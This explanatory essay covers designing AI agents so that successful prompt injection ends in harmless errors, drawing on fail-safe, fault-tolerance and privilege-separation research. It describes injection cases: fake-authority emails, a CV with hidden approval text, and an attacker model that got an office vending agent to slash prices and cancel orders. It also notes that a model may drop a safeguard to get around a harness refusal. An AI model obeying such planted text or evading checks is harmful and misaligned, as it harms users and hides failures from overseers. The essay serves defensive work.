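# Designing AI agents so that successful attacks end in harmless errors

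## What a successful attack on an AI agent is, and the ways it can end

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser, a database or a command shell. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and some of them write text to try to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. AI companies train their models to resist it and add filters to catch it, and these defenses have improved a great deal, but they do not stop every attack. Another approach assumes that some attacks will succeed, and aims to set up an agent's tools and permissions so that a hijacked agent can make only small mistakes that somebody will notice and can fix.

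### How an agent works and how an attacker gets in

A shop might use an agent for customer service that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. Most customers tell the truth, but some do not. When a customer writes about a broken vase, the agent follows the general agent loop described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The model starts with the task and a system message, in which the developer sets out the model's role and lists its tools. It writes out its reasoning, chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as an order number. The harness, which is the ordinary program code around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model uses that result to choose its next step, and the loop repeats until the task is complete or a stopping rule ends it.

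In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define an agent partly as a system that people check on far less often than it acts. This matters for risk because, as they point out, a person can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, whereas an agent with access to a financial account may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

The model receives everything in the loop as one long sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Special markers show where the developer's instructions end and where a customer's message or a tool's result begins. But the markers are tokens too, and Hofer and colleagues note that the model's architecture does not enforce the separation they mark. A command inside an email goes through the same processing as a command from the developer.

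In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training can make it favour the developer's instructions but can't guarantee that it will. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because outsiders can get it to use privileges on their behalf that they don't have themselves.

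An attacker can target an agent without talking to it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page, document or email and waits for an agent to fetch it. A successful injection, direct or indirect, leads to compromise, meaning that the attacker determines some or all of what the model outputs.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even if someone found a way to separate instructions from data, much of the problem would remain. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and whether the agent should issue the refund depends on whether the claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will also ignore genuine approvals. The paper extends this into an informal impossibility argument, in which an attacker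 can always make a false claim that would justify the requested action if it were true. An agent that can't check the claim will sometimes obey a liar if it accepts such claims, and sometimes fail an honest person if it rejects them.

Their experiments support this, at least for email. Two commercial-grade filters did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at telling emails that falsely claimed authority from neutral ones. An automated attacker that manipulated the context of a request, such as who was asking and on what authority, succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks had worked against the same assistant. The argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim. A shop can look up whether an earlier refund went through, so a lie about that may not work, but it is harder to establish whether a vase arrived broken.

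### How often attacks still succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's stated goal in a test. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

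If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once in about 140 tries, and sending a message costs almost nothing. Real attempts are less uniform. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The competition also favoured the attackers, who could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

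Those attackers, however, were human. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. On a replica of the same competition, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often against the same model, at an average rate of 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

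Anthropic's results are similar. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, while in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did as well or better on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). However, a success rate of zero applies only to the attacks tested. Dziemian and colleagues point to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which adapted its attacks to each defence and got past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

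The best evidence that AI agents can resist prompt injection is a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who invited people to email an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it. About 6,000 attempts failed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this as a sign that training now makes injection much harder, but he still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

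### Assuming that the model is already compromised

If some attacks will succeed and nobody can tell in advance which, a designer can assume that the attacker controls the model's output and ask what can still happen, instead of estimating the odds. Willison (2023) gave an early version of this assumption in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, advising developers to assume that anyone who can get text into the system can trigger any action available to the model, and then to limit the damage. David C likewise equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker were given the agent's tools directly.

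For the shop, this means imagining that the dishonest customer operates the agent's tools directly. If the refund tool will pay any sum to any account, the customer can take all the money it can draw on. If it will only return the price of an order to the card that paid for it, the customer can get back only money they once spent, and perhaps keep the vase. This reasoning does not depend on how clever the message was or which model the shop uses, so it still holds when a new attack appears, but it requires a complete list of what the tools can do. Restricting the tool can also reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes correctly, because an honest customer sometimes needs a refund that the tool will not give.

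Security engineers divide such a system into sources and sinks. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous when attacker-influenced content reaches it. The customers' messages are a source, and the refund tool and the ability to send email are sinks. An attack needs both a source and a sink, but the shop cannot remove the source because the agent's job is to read messages from strangers. Most of the useful security work is therefore at the sinks and on the paths that lead to them.

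### The comparison with a human employee

A case similar to the refund agent appears in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), a post by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu. They observe that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through deception and pressure. One email from 2025 posed as a follow-up on restructuring materials. Among ordinary office errands, it mentioned that the reader's assistant had full authorisation to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked in half of OpenAI's tests with one particular user request. A filter that screens incoming text is poorly suited to catching such an email, they argue, because it would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

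Employers have long had this problem with human workers. A support worker who can give refunds and gift cards will meet customers who claim that an earlier refund never arrived, or who make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects that someone will still mislead the worker, so it also builds controls into the worker's software, such as a cap on refunds to one customer or a warning on likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human in the agent's position would work under, and then build those.

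The comparison is useful because a refund ceiling works the same way whether the person or model issuing the refunds was careless, tricked or bullied. OpenAI gives no figures for how much such limits reduce losses, though, and the comparison is imperfect. The company expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but concedes that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. Attacks on models may also be easier to repeat. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A con artist who fools one support worker has to start again with the next, but if a shop uses the same model for every customer, an attack that works once may work in many conversations. Limits copied from human workplaces may therefore be too loose if they apply only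 to one conversation at a time.

### Four endings

Once a malicious message has taken hold of the model, the episode can end in four ways.

The agent may still do the task correctly after a successful attack. For example, OpenAI's Safe Url, a check on information leaving ChatGPT, blocks a suspicious transmission and directs the agent to try another way of meeting the user's request. If the agent finds one, the user gets a correct result without the attacker gaining anything.

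An attack can also end in a visible failure, which the user or operator can see as a refusal, a stop or an error message. For example, a refund tool rejects an excessive amount, and the customer reads that a member of staff will have to look at the case. This causes a delay and may annoy an honest customer, but everyone involved knows that something did not go through.

A silent wrong answer is an incorrect result that looks normal. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees a favourable assessment like any other. At the shop, the agent might write in its notes that a customer has proved the damage when the customer has only claimed it.

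The last way an attack can end is in a harmful action. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack a live agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The system allowed no price below $0.50, and that limit held, but it protected almost none of the stock's value. Apparently no comparable limit protected other customers' orders.

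Designers who follow this approach count a correct result or a visible failure as a success and a harmful action as a defeat, but they disagree about silent wrong answers. Some would tolerate them because no money has moved, no data has left, and a person still decides whether to act on the answer. Others object that a person can only correct an answer they have reason to doubt. OpenAI's stated goal for ChatGPT is that dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive information should not happen silently, so a misleading summary would not violate it.

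An attack may need very little action to cause harm, as a scenario from the competition shows. A user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is minor and easy to reverse, but the user misses the deadline because the summary looked complete.

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves the system in a state that causes little or no harm. A check that stops working can either fail closed or fail open. When the shop's fraud check times out, it fails closed if the refund waits and fails open if the refund goes ahead. Failing closed turns a possible harmful action into a visible failure, but it also delays refunds to honest customers whenever the check is down. It does nothing about the false note in the customer's file, because writing a note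 never triggers the fraud check.

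## Fail-safe design in software security and control engineering

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers working on shared computers and control engineers working on aircraft and refineries had to decide what a broken or subverted system should do. Agent designers have adopted much of their vocabulary and several of their arguments, but some of those arguments rest on assumptions that do not hold for agents.

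### Refusing by default

The best-known argument for fail-safe defaults is in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on preventing unauthorised use of information in shared computers. Fail-safe defaults is one of the tutorial's eight design principles, and Saltzer and Schroeder credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, everyone starts without access, and the rules list the cases in which someone gets it. The opposite scheme starts with access and lists the cases to refuse. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), a set of slides for a university security course, reproduces the page containing the argument.

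One reason given for denying access by default is that the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some of the files. Those files stay closed if the system denies access by default, but would be open if it allowed access by default.

Saltzer and Schroeder's other reason, which gets less attention, is that mistakes are easier to detect in a mechanism that grants permission. Such a mechanism tends to fail by refusing access, which people will notice quickly, whereas one that excludes tends to fail by allowing access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Suppose the shop's refund tool pays only to countries on a list, and a programmer forgets Portugal. A Portuguese customer will complain within days. If the tool instead pays everyone except the accounts on a blocklist, and the programmer forgets a known fraudster, honest customers still get their refunds and only the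 fraudster learns of the mistake.

They apply the same reasoning to the size of the mechanism. Ordinary users do not try improper routes into a system, so ordinary use will not reveal them. Somebody has to read the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is small. The code that checks refunds in a harness can be small enough to read this way, but a language model cannot, which is a reason to put the limit in the harness.

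Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people notice mistaken refusals assumes that a person wanted what the system refused. When a harness refuses an agent's request, the model receives the refusal first. The model may try another tool, skip the step, or even drop a safeguard to get around the refusal, and the user then sees what looks like a finished task. The argument therefore applies to agents only if the harness also reports refusals to a person.

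### Stopping, silence and wrong output

Research on fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working when parts of it break, starts from how a component behaves once it has failed. The most convenient case is a fail-stop processor, which Schneider defined in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984) by three properties: it halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see, the others can tell that it has halted, and part of its storage survives so that another processor can pick up the task.

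*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al., 2004) defines a fail-silent system as one whose failures consist, to an acceptable extent, of producing no output at all. A wrong answer that looks normal is not "silent" in this sense, because it is still an output. The paper calls a failure that comes without a warning an unsignaled failure.

At the other extreme is Byzantine failure, in which a component can do anything, including acting maliciously and colluding with other faulty components. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) shows how many copies of a service are needed to survive *t* failures. If the copies are fail-stop, *t* + 1 are enough, because any answer that appears is correct and only one copy has to keep working. If they can fail in Byzantine ways, the service needs 2*t* + 1 copies so that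 correct answers outnumber wrong ones. For example, surviving two failures takes three copies if the failures are fail-stop and five if they are Byzantine.

A compromised model is a Byzantine component, because the attacker can choose its output, including any assurance that nothing is wrong. Running three copies of an agent and taking the majority answer protects against such a component only if the copies fail independently. Schneider gets this independence by isolating processors physically and electrically. Three copies of one model that read the same email have no comparable isolation, so a message that fools one will probably fool the others. Using different models should help somewhat, although Dziemian and colleagues found a family of near-identical attacks that worked on nine models.

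Schneider's 1984 paper describes a method that transfers better, which approximates a fail-stop processor using ordinary ones. To tolerate one failure, two processors run the same program and three others hold copies of its storage. Whenever the program tries to write to storage, the storage processors compare the two requests and make the change only if they match. If the requests differ or one is missing, the storage processors record the failure where the rest of the system can read it and signal both program processors to halt. They check only the write requests, where an error could start to affect the rest of the system, and not how the program processors computed them. A designer of agents puts checks at the sinks for a similar reason. The method is only an approximation because enough simultaneous failures can disable all the error detection in any finite amount of hardware.

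An agent's harness can reject a refund larger than the price of the order and stop the conversation, whatever the model's reasoning. But it has no trustworthy second request to compare with the first, so it has to rely on fixed rules, and a false note that breaks none of them goes into the customer's file.

Whether that note counts as a breach of fail-safe design depends on the definition. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger. The definition doesn't require the system to stop or give a warning. A shop that occasionally loses the price of a vase to a liar could meet it, and so could an agent that gives wrong answers, if those answers do little enough harm. Applying the definition requires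 knowing how much harm a wrong answer does, which is much easier to judge for a refund than for a note that someone may rely on next year.

### How long a dangerous failure stays hidden

Industrial safety engineers can quantify failures that give no warning. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as the sensors, logic unit and valves that shut off a pipe when the pressure gets too high. Such a system rarely has to act, so it can be broken for months without anyone noticing.

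The standard classifies failures as safe or dangerous, and as detected or undetected by the system's own diagnostics. A valve that closes when it should not has failed safely, since production stops and the pressure falls, while a valve stuck open has failed dangerously. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* uses the four resulting classes and describes a design that turns a dangerous failure into a safe one as soon as the diagnostics detect it. A diagnostic channel controls a second switch, wired in series with the output, and cuts the power when it finds a fault.

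The main measure for a system that acts only occasionally is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work at the moment someone needs it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of workshop slides from an industry group, gives the standard's formulas. For a single channel without backup they combine into:

PFD = λ_DU × (T/2 + R) + λ_DD × M

Here λ_DU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and λ_DD the rate of dangerous detected ones. T is the interval between proof tests, in which engineers exercise the equipment to find hidden faults. R is the average repair time after a test finds one, and M is the average time to restore the system after the diagnostics find one. The interval appears as T/2 because a hidden failure can begin at any time between two tests, and so lasts for half the interval on average. If repairs are quick, almost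 everything comes from one term:

PFD ≈ λ_DU × T/2

If a system has 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, or one every fifty years, and is tested yearly, its probability of failing on demand is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01, or one in a hundred. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.02 × 1/24, or about 0.0008 (one in 1,200), even though the equipment breaks just as often. The standard sorts systems into four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the most demanding. By this measure alone, the change in testing moves the system from the edge of level 1 into level 3. If diagnostics caught every one of these failures at once and repairs took eight hours, the protection would be missing for eight hours per failure instead of an average of 4,380, and the probability would fall further, to about 0.00002.

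These figures assume that a test finds every hidden fault, and real tests do not. The slides give the example of a shut-off valve that engineers open and close, time and inspect, but do not test for internal leaks. Leaks make up 15% of its failures, so the tests cover only 85%. Faults that the tests miss stay in place until someone replaces or fully overhauls the equipment. Suppose, for the system above, that this happens every ten years:

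| Interval between tests | Tests find every hidden failure | Tests find 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.0100 | 0.0190 |
| One month | 0.0008 | 0.0108 |

A monthly test that misses a tenth of the faults leaves the system slightly less safe than a perfect yearly test would. Testing more often than that hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from faults the test cannot find. In the 61508 Association's own example of a complete system with three sensors and two valves, realistic test coverage lowers the risk reduction factor from 717 to 295.

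Backup copies add less protection when a single cause can make them all fail. In the same example, either of the two valves can shut the pipe, but the calculation assumes that a tenth of valve failures have a cause that affects both at once. These shared failures account for about nine tenths of the pair's total probability of failure. For copies of a single language model reading the same malicious text, the fraction of failures that are shared is presumably much higher than a tenth.

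A prompt injection rate does not belong in this formula, which describes random hardware failures. An attacker can wait until a check is down, or disable the check and then create the emergency. The effect of time still applies, since a wrong entry that a sampled audit finds after a week has had less opportunity to cause harm than one that stays in the file for a year. Running the audit more often does not help with kinds of wrong entry that it cannot recognise.

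### An attack on the safety system itself

In 2017 attackers got into equipment meant to make failures safe. The National's *US reveals charges against 4 Russian officials over hacking campaigns* (2022) reports that US prosecutors accused Evgeny Gladkikh, an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, of conspiring to hack a foreign refinery between May and September 2017. According to the indictment, the conspirators installed the Triton malware on a safety system made by Schneider Electric. Someone who controls such a system could deliberately create a dangerous undetected failure by making it appear to work but not respond to dangerous pressure.

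Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system responded by shutting down the refinery. This happened twice, according to JD Supra's summary of the charges. The design kept the plant physically safe even with an attacker inside the safety equipment.

The second shutdown means that the first one did not end the attack. In an often repeated account, engineers blamed the first shutdown on a mechanical fault, which would make this a clear case of a safe failure hiding an attack. That detail is less well established than the shutdowns themselves, but it is plausible, because industrial plants also shut down for innocent reasons and engineers can't tell the cause from an emergency stop alone. The shop has a similar problem when its refund tool rejects an amount. Staff who see only the rejection can't tell whether the customer mistyped a number or was testing where the limit lies.

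### When stopping is not safe

A refinery can stop because its engineers have worked out how to leave it in a state that harms nobody. Massacci argues in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed that refusing access would also leave a system in a harmless state. They wrote about systems meant to give people information. A user whose request is refused has the same information as before, so the refusal does no harm. But when software controls a physical object, a refusal can leave the object doing something dangerous.

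Massacci's example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. An attack flooded its internet connection with traffic, and the heaters rebooted to try to reconnect. The connection stayed down, so they kept rebooting, which eventually shut off the heating for a block of homes. The heating stayed off until people disconnected the system by hand after a freezing week. He also cites the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots tried to take control back from anti-stall software. Nine seconds later the software, acting on faulty sensor readings, pushed the aircraft into a dive.

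A door can need two defaults. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets people inside leave in an emergency. An office agent can have the same problem without controlling anything physical. If it cancels a traveller's hotel to book another, and the harness then blocks the new booking, the traveller is left without a room.

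Control engineers can use the Simplex architecture for machines that cannot simply halt. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it in the 1990s to let advanced software run a physical system even when the software could not be fully verified. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but may contain errors, with a simple one that performs less well but is verified to be able to keep the system safe. A monitor selects which controller acts.

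The engineers first work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its safety limits. Many times a second, the monitor then measures the current state and calculates where the complex controller's proposed command would leave the system at the next cycle. If that state is recoverable, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the system is still recoverable. The monitor may return control to the complex controller once the system is well away from the boundary of the recoverable states.

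For example, a cart runs on a track that ends at a wall. The simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared, so from a speed of *v* metres per second it needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. The cart is moving at 10 metres per second when the complex controller issues a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. This would move the cart 1.01 metres and raise its speed to 10.2 metres per second, from which it would need 10.4 metres to stop. If the wall is 12 metres away, 10.99 metres would remain, so the monitor allows the command. If the wall is 11 metres away, only 9.99 metres would remain, so the monitor immediately switches to the simple controller, and the cart stops one metre short of the wall.

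The monitor responds the same way whether a programming error or a hostile takeover caused the complex controller to command acceleration, so Simplex fits the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. The guarantee still depends on the simple controller, the monitor and the measurements, so an attacker who can falsify the measured distance to the wall can crash the cart.

An agent working in an office or on the web often lacks two things that the cart has: a known safe state that it can reliably reach, and a boundary that a monitor can measure. An email cannot be stopped once it has gone out, and no instrument can measure how close a conversation is to disclosing a trade secret. Some parts of an agent's work do come close to meeting both conditions. A daily ceiling on the shop's refunds works rather like a small Simplex monitor, because the total refunded today is a number and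 passing further requests to a member of staff is usually safe. But a monitor has no comparable way to measure whether a note in a customer's file is true.

### Carrying on after the error

All of these designs stop something or switch to something else when they find an error. Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (2004), instead tried letting C programs continue after memory errors. A C program sometimes writes incoming data to a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory, without checking that the data fits. An attacker who sends too much data can overwrite the neighbouring memory, often with code that the server then runs.

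Earlier researchers had built compilers that check every memory access and end the program when a check fails. Rinard and colleagues kept the checks but let the program continue, discarding writes outside a buffer and returning invented values for reads outside one. These values run through the small whole numbers, with zero and one most frequent. They vary because one file manager, Midnight Commander, would search past the end of a buffer for a slash character and would have searched forever if no invented value matched it.

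Their main example is Mutt, an email program. Mutt converts the names of mail folders from one text encoding to another, and its programmers assumed that a name could at most double in length, but it can grow by a factor of up to 7/3. Given such a name, the ordinary version of Mutt overwrites its own memory and crashes, and the version that stops at errors exits before the user sees anything. The failure-oblivious version drops the characters that don't fit and asks the mail server for a folder with the shortened name. The server replies that no such folder exists. Mutt already has code to handle that reply, so an attack using such a name becomes an ordinary invalid input, and the user can go on to read mail in other folders.

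This worked partly because the shortened name matched nothing. Had it matched another folder, Mutt could have opened the wrong one without any warning.

In all five programs tested, the method blocked the known attack and let users carry on. The experiments also showed that stopping at every memory error can make a program unusable and give attackers an easy way to shut it down. In the mail reader Pine, one malicious message in the mailbox made the stopping version exit every time it started, so the user could not read any mail until they had removed the message with another program. The stopping version of Sendmail, a mail server, could not run at all, because Sendmail makes a memory error every time it wakes up to check for messages. When the researchers flooded the Apache web server with attacks, the failure-oblivious version handled 5.7 times as many legitimate requests as the stopping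 version, which had to keep restarting processes.

Rinard and colleagues attribute the good results to a short error propagation distance, their term for how far an error's effects spread through later computation. A server answers one request and moves on to the next, so an error in handling one has little effect on those that follow. The researchers expect the method to suit numerical programs less well, because a single wrong value can affect much of the result.

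In *DieHard* (2006), Berger and Zorn object that systems of this kind give "no assurance to programmers that their programs are executing correctly". Rinard and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that an invented value may send a program down a path its programmers never anticipated, with unacceptable results, and consider this risk unavoidable in any method that makes programs more resilient to errors. They also write that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research", and that programmers who suffer less from errors will have less reason to fix them. They compare this to the bystander effect, in which people do less because they expect something else to handle the problem, and suggest banning the method during development. Their compiler can log the errors it hides, though this helps administrators only if they read the log. The log showed how often Sendmail was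 failing.

Berger and Zorn's system can run several copies of a program at once, each with its data at different random places in memory. A stray write is then likely to damage different data in each copy, and the system compares the copies' outputs before sending anything. If two agree, both very probably ran safely. The copies are much less likely to fail in the same way because they differ in the respect that the error depends on. It is hard to see what could be randomised to get the same effect with several copies of a language model that all read the same persuasive email.

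For the shop, the useful part of failure-oblivious computing is that it turns an attack into an ordinary invalid input. If the harness expects an order number and receives a paragraph of instructions, it can discard the paragraph and report that it found no such order. Inventing missing values is riskier. If the harness fills in zero when the fraud check returns no score, the check fails open and the refund is in effect approved. Error propagation distance also distinguishes the shop's possible mistakes better than immediate harm does. A wrong reply may affect only one conversation, but a false note in a customer's file can affect every later conversation about that customer.

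## Passing only restricted values from untrusted text to the part that acts

The shop's harness can discard a paragraph of instructions that appears where it expects an order number, but this only helps if the model that issues refunds has not already read the paragraph. In an ordinary agent, one model both reads customers' messages and chooses which tools to use, so an attacker who takes control of it can also issue refunds. Privilege separation gives these two jobs to separate models, and its security depends on what the model that reads messages may pass to the model that uses tools.

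### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the version of this approach that most later designs start from. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tools, but never reads text that a stranger could have written. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools, and the designer assumes that it may misbehave at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary code in the harness, passes information between the two models.

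Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model issues a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1 without showing it to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller pastes the email into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the reply as VAR2 and reports only that a summary exists. The privileged model writes a message to the user with VAR2 in place of the summary, and the controller fills in the text when it displays the message. VAR1 and VAR2 are opaque variables, which the privileged model can pass along but cannot read.

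If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, that order reaches only a model that cannot delete anything. The user is less well protected, because the summary may be false or may try to trick them. Willison imagines a summary that asks the user to paste their private data, disguised as scrambled text, into a website in return for a funny picture. He calls his own proposal "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

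Hiding a value from the privileged model also does not ensure that the value is correct. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) repeats an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address into an opaque variable. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model extract a different address, and the privileged model, following its plan exactly, sends the document there.

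*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) supports this with computer-checked proofs. In Dongol's model of the plain pattern, an injection cannot add a tool call but can corrupt the quarantined model's answers. Private data can also still leak in this model, through the values the plan uses. DeepMind's remedy labels every value with its origin and checks the label before a tool runs.

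### When the action depends on the text

Opaque variables also rule out a good deal of useful work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event. The quarantined model can find the request, but its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can't read. The privileged model needs only a yes or a no to decide whether to create the event, but it can't get that without opening the emails and exposing itself to whatever they contain.

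Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and personal errands, by whether the agent's choice of actions depends on what it reads. The choice depended on the reading in 5% of the general office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the tasks involving the messaging service Slack and 44% of the banking tasks.

Willison's original post already allowed an exception for a quarantined model that only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, since the controller can check that the output is one of them before passing it on. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) applies this to an agent that looks through files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and returns only true or false. An attacker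 can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by putting a real invoice in it. Using a separate model for each file matters because a single model that read them all could give wrong answers about every file after reading one malicious file.

Costa and colleagues rank types of value by how much information they can carry, from true or false, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text, which has no limit. A rule can then allow a true-or-false answer to influence an action but forbid free text from doing so. In the meeting example, the privileged model receives the yes or no, then the event details in an opaque variable. Costa and colleagues left these restricted outputs out of the version they tested because few of the benchmark's tasks needed them.

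### Which types may pass

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) turned the exception into a general method and measured its drawbacks. The designer first decides what the privileged model needs to know and writes a schema, a list of named fields with a type for each. Only four types may pass: integers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a fixed list of phrases that the designer has already checked. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the fields, and the model provider's structured-output feature forces its answer to fit the schema. The completed values then go to the privileged model, while any free text has to stay in an opaque variable. The privileged model can send anything to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model has no tools to misuse.

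For the shop, the handoff might contain an order number, a reason from a list ("arrived broken", "wrong item", "never arrived", "other") and whether the customer attached a photo. The privileged model would never read the story about the vase. It would also miss anything the list leaves out, so cases marked "other" should probably go to a member of staff.

A handoff can contain several values or a short list of them. Jacob and colleagues keep lists short to prevent what they call decoding attacks. A long list of numbers can spell out a sentence, and a capable model may notice it. For example, 72, 101, 108, 112 is "Help" in the standard character codes. The same reasoning suggests limiting the size of each number, because an integer of 300 digits has room for about 140 characters. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot convey a command because a command needs free text, which is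 convincing for a score from 0 to 10 but less so for an integer that long.

In Dongol's more careful statement of the underlying assumption, the privileged model must not treat as an instruction any value that the filter can let through. Whether this holds depends on the model as well as the filter, because no filter would work with a model that read every value as a command. If the assumption holds, then for any plan the agent takes exactly the steps it would take if its model never obeyed untrusted text.

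### Three agents with and without the restriction

Jacob and colleagues built an undefended and a defended version of three agents, choosing tasks for which opaque variables are not enough.

On WebShop, a simulated online store with about 1.2 million products, the shopping agent tries to buy the item that best fits a request. The attacker adds a line to a product review, claiming that the item is a banned substance and telling the agent to go back and buy something else. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads one review at a time and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page.

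The calendar agent arranges a meeting by exchanging emails with another person. In the attack, that person replies with a request for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions. In the defended version, a quarantined model turns the email thread into a list of suggested times, each chosen from the one-hour slots in a simulated week. It puts the meeting's description in an opaque variable. The privileged model compares the times with the user's calendar and either replies or books the meeting. When it replies, a separate model that has not read the thread drafts the email.

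The third agent fixes bugs in open-source software, starting from reports that anyone can submit. The attack adds a one-sentence request for an unrelated file to the report. In the defended version, the quarantined model explores the code and hands over a bug category from a list of 52, an estimate of how extensive the fix will be, and a list of suspicious places. It gives each place as a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior". A planning model that has seen only this handoff writes three possible plans. A judge that has read the report picks one but may return only its number. The privileged model then writes the fix.

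| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

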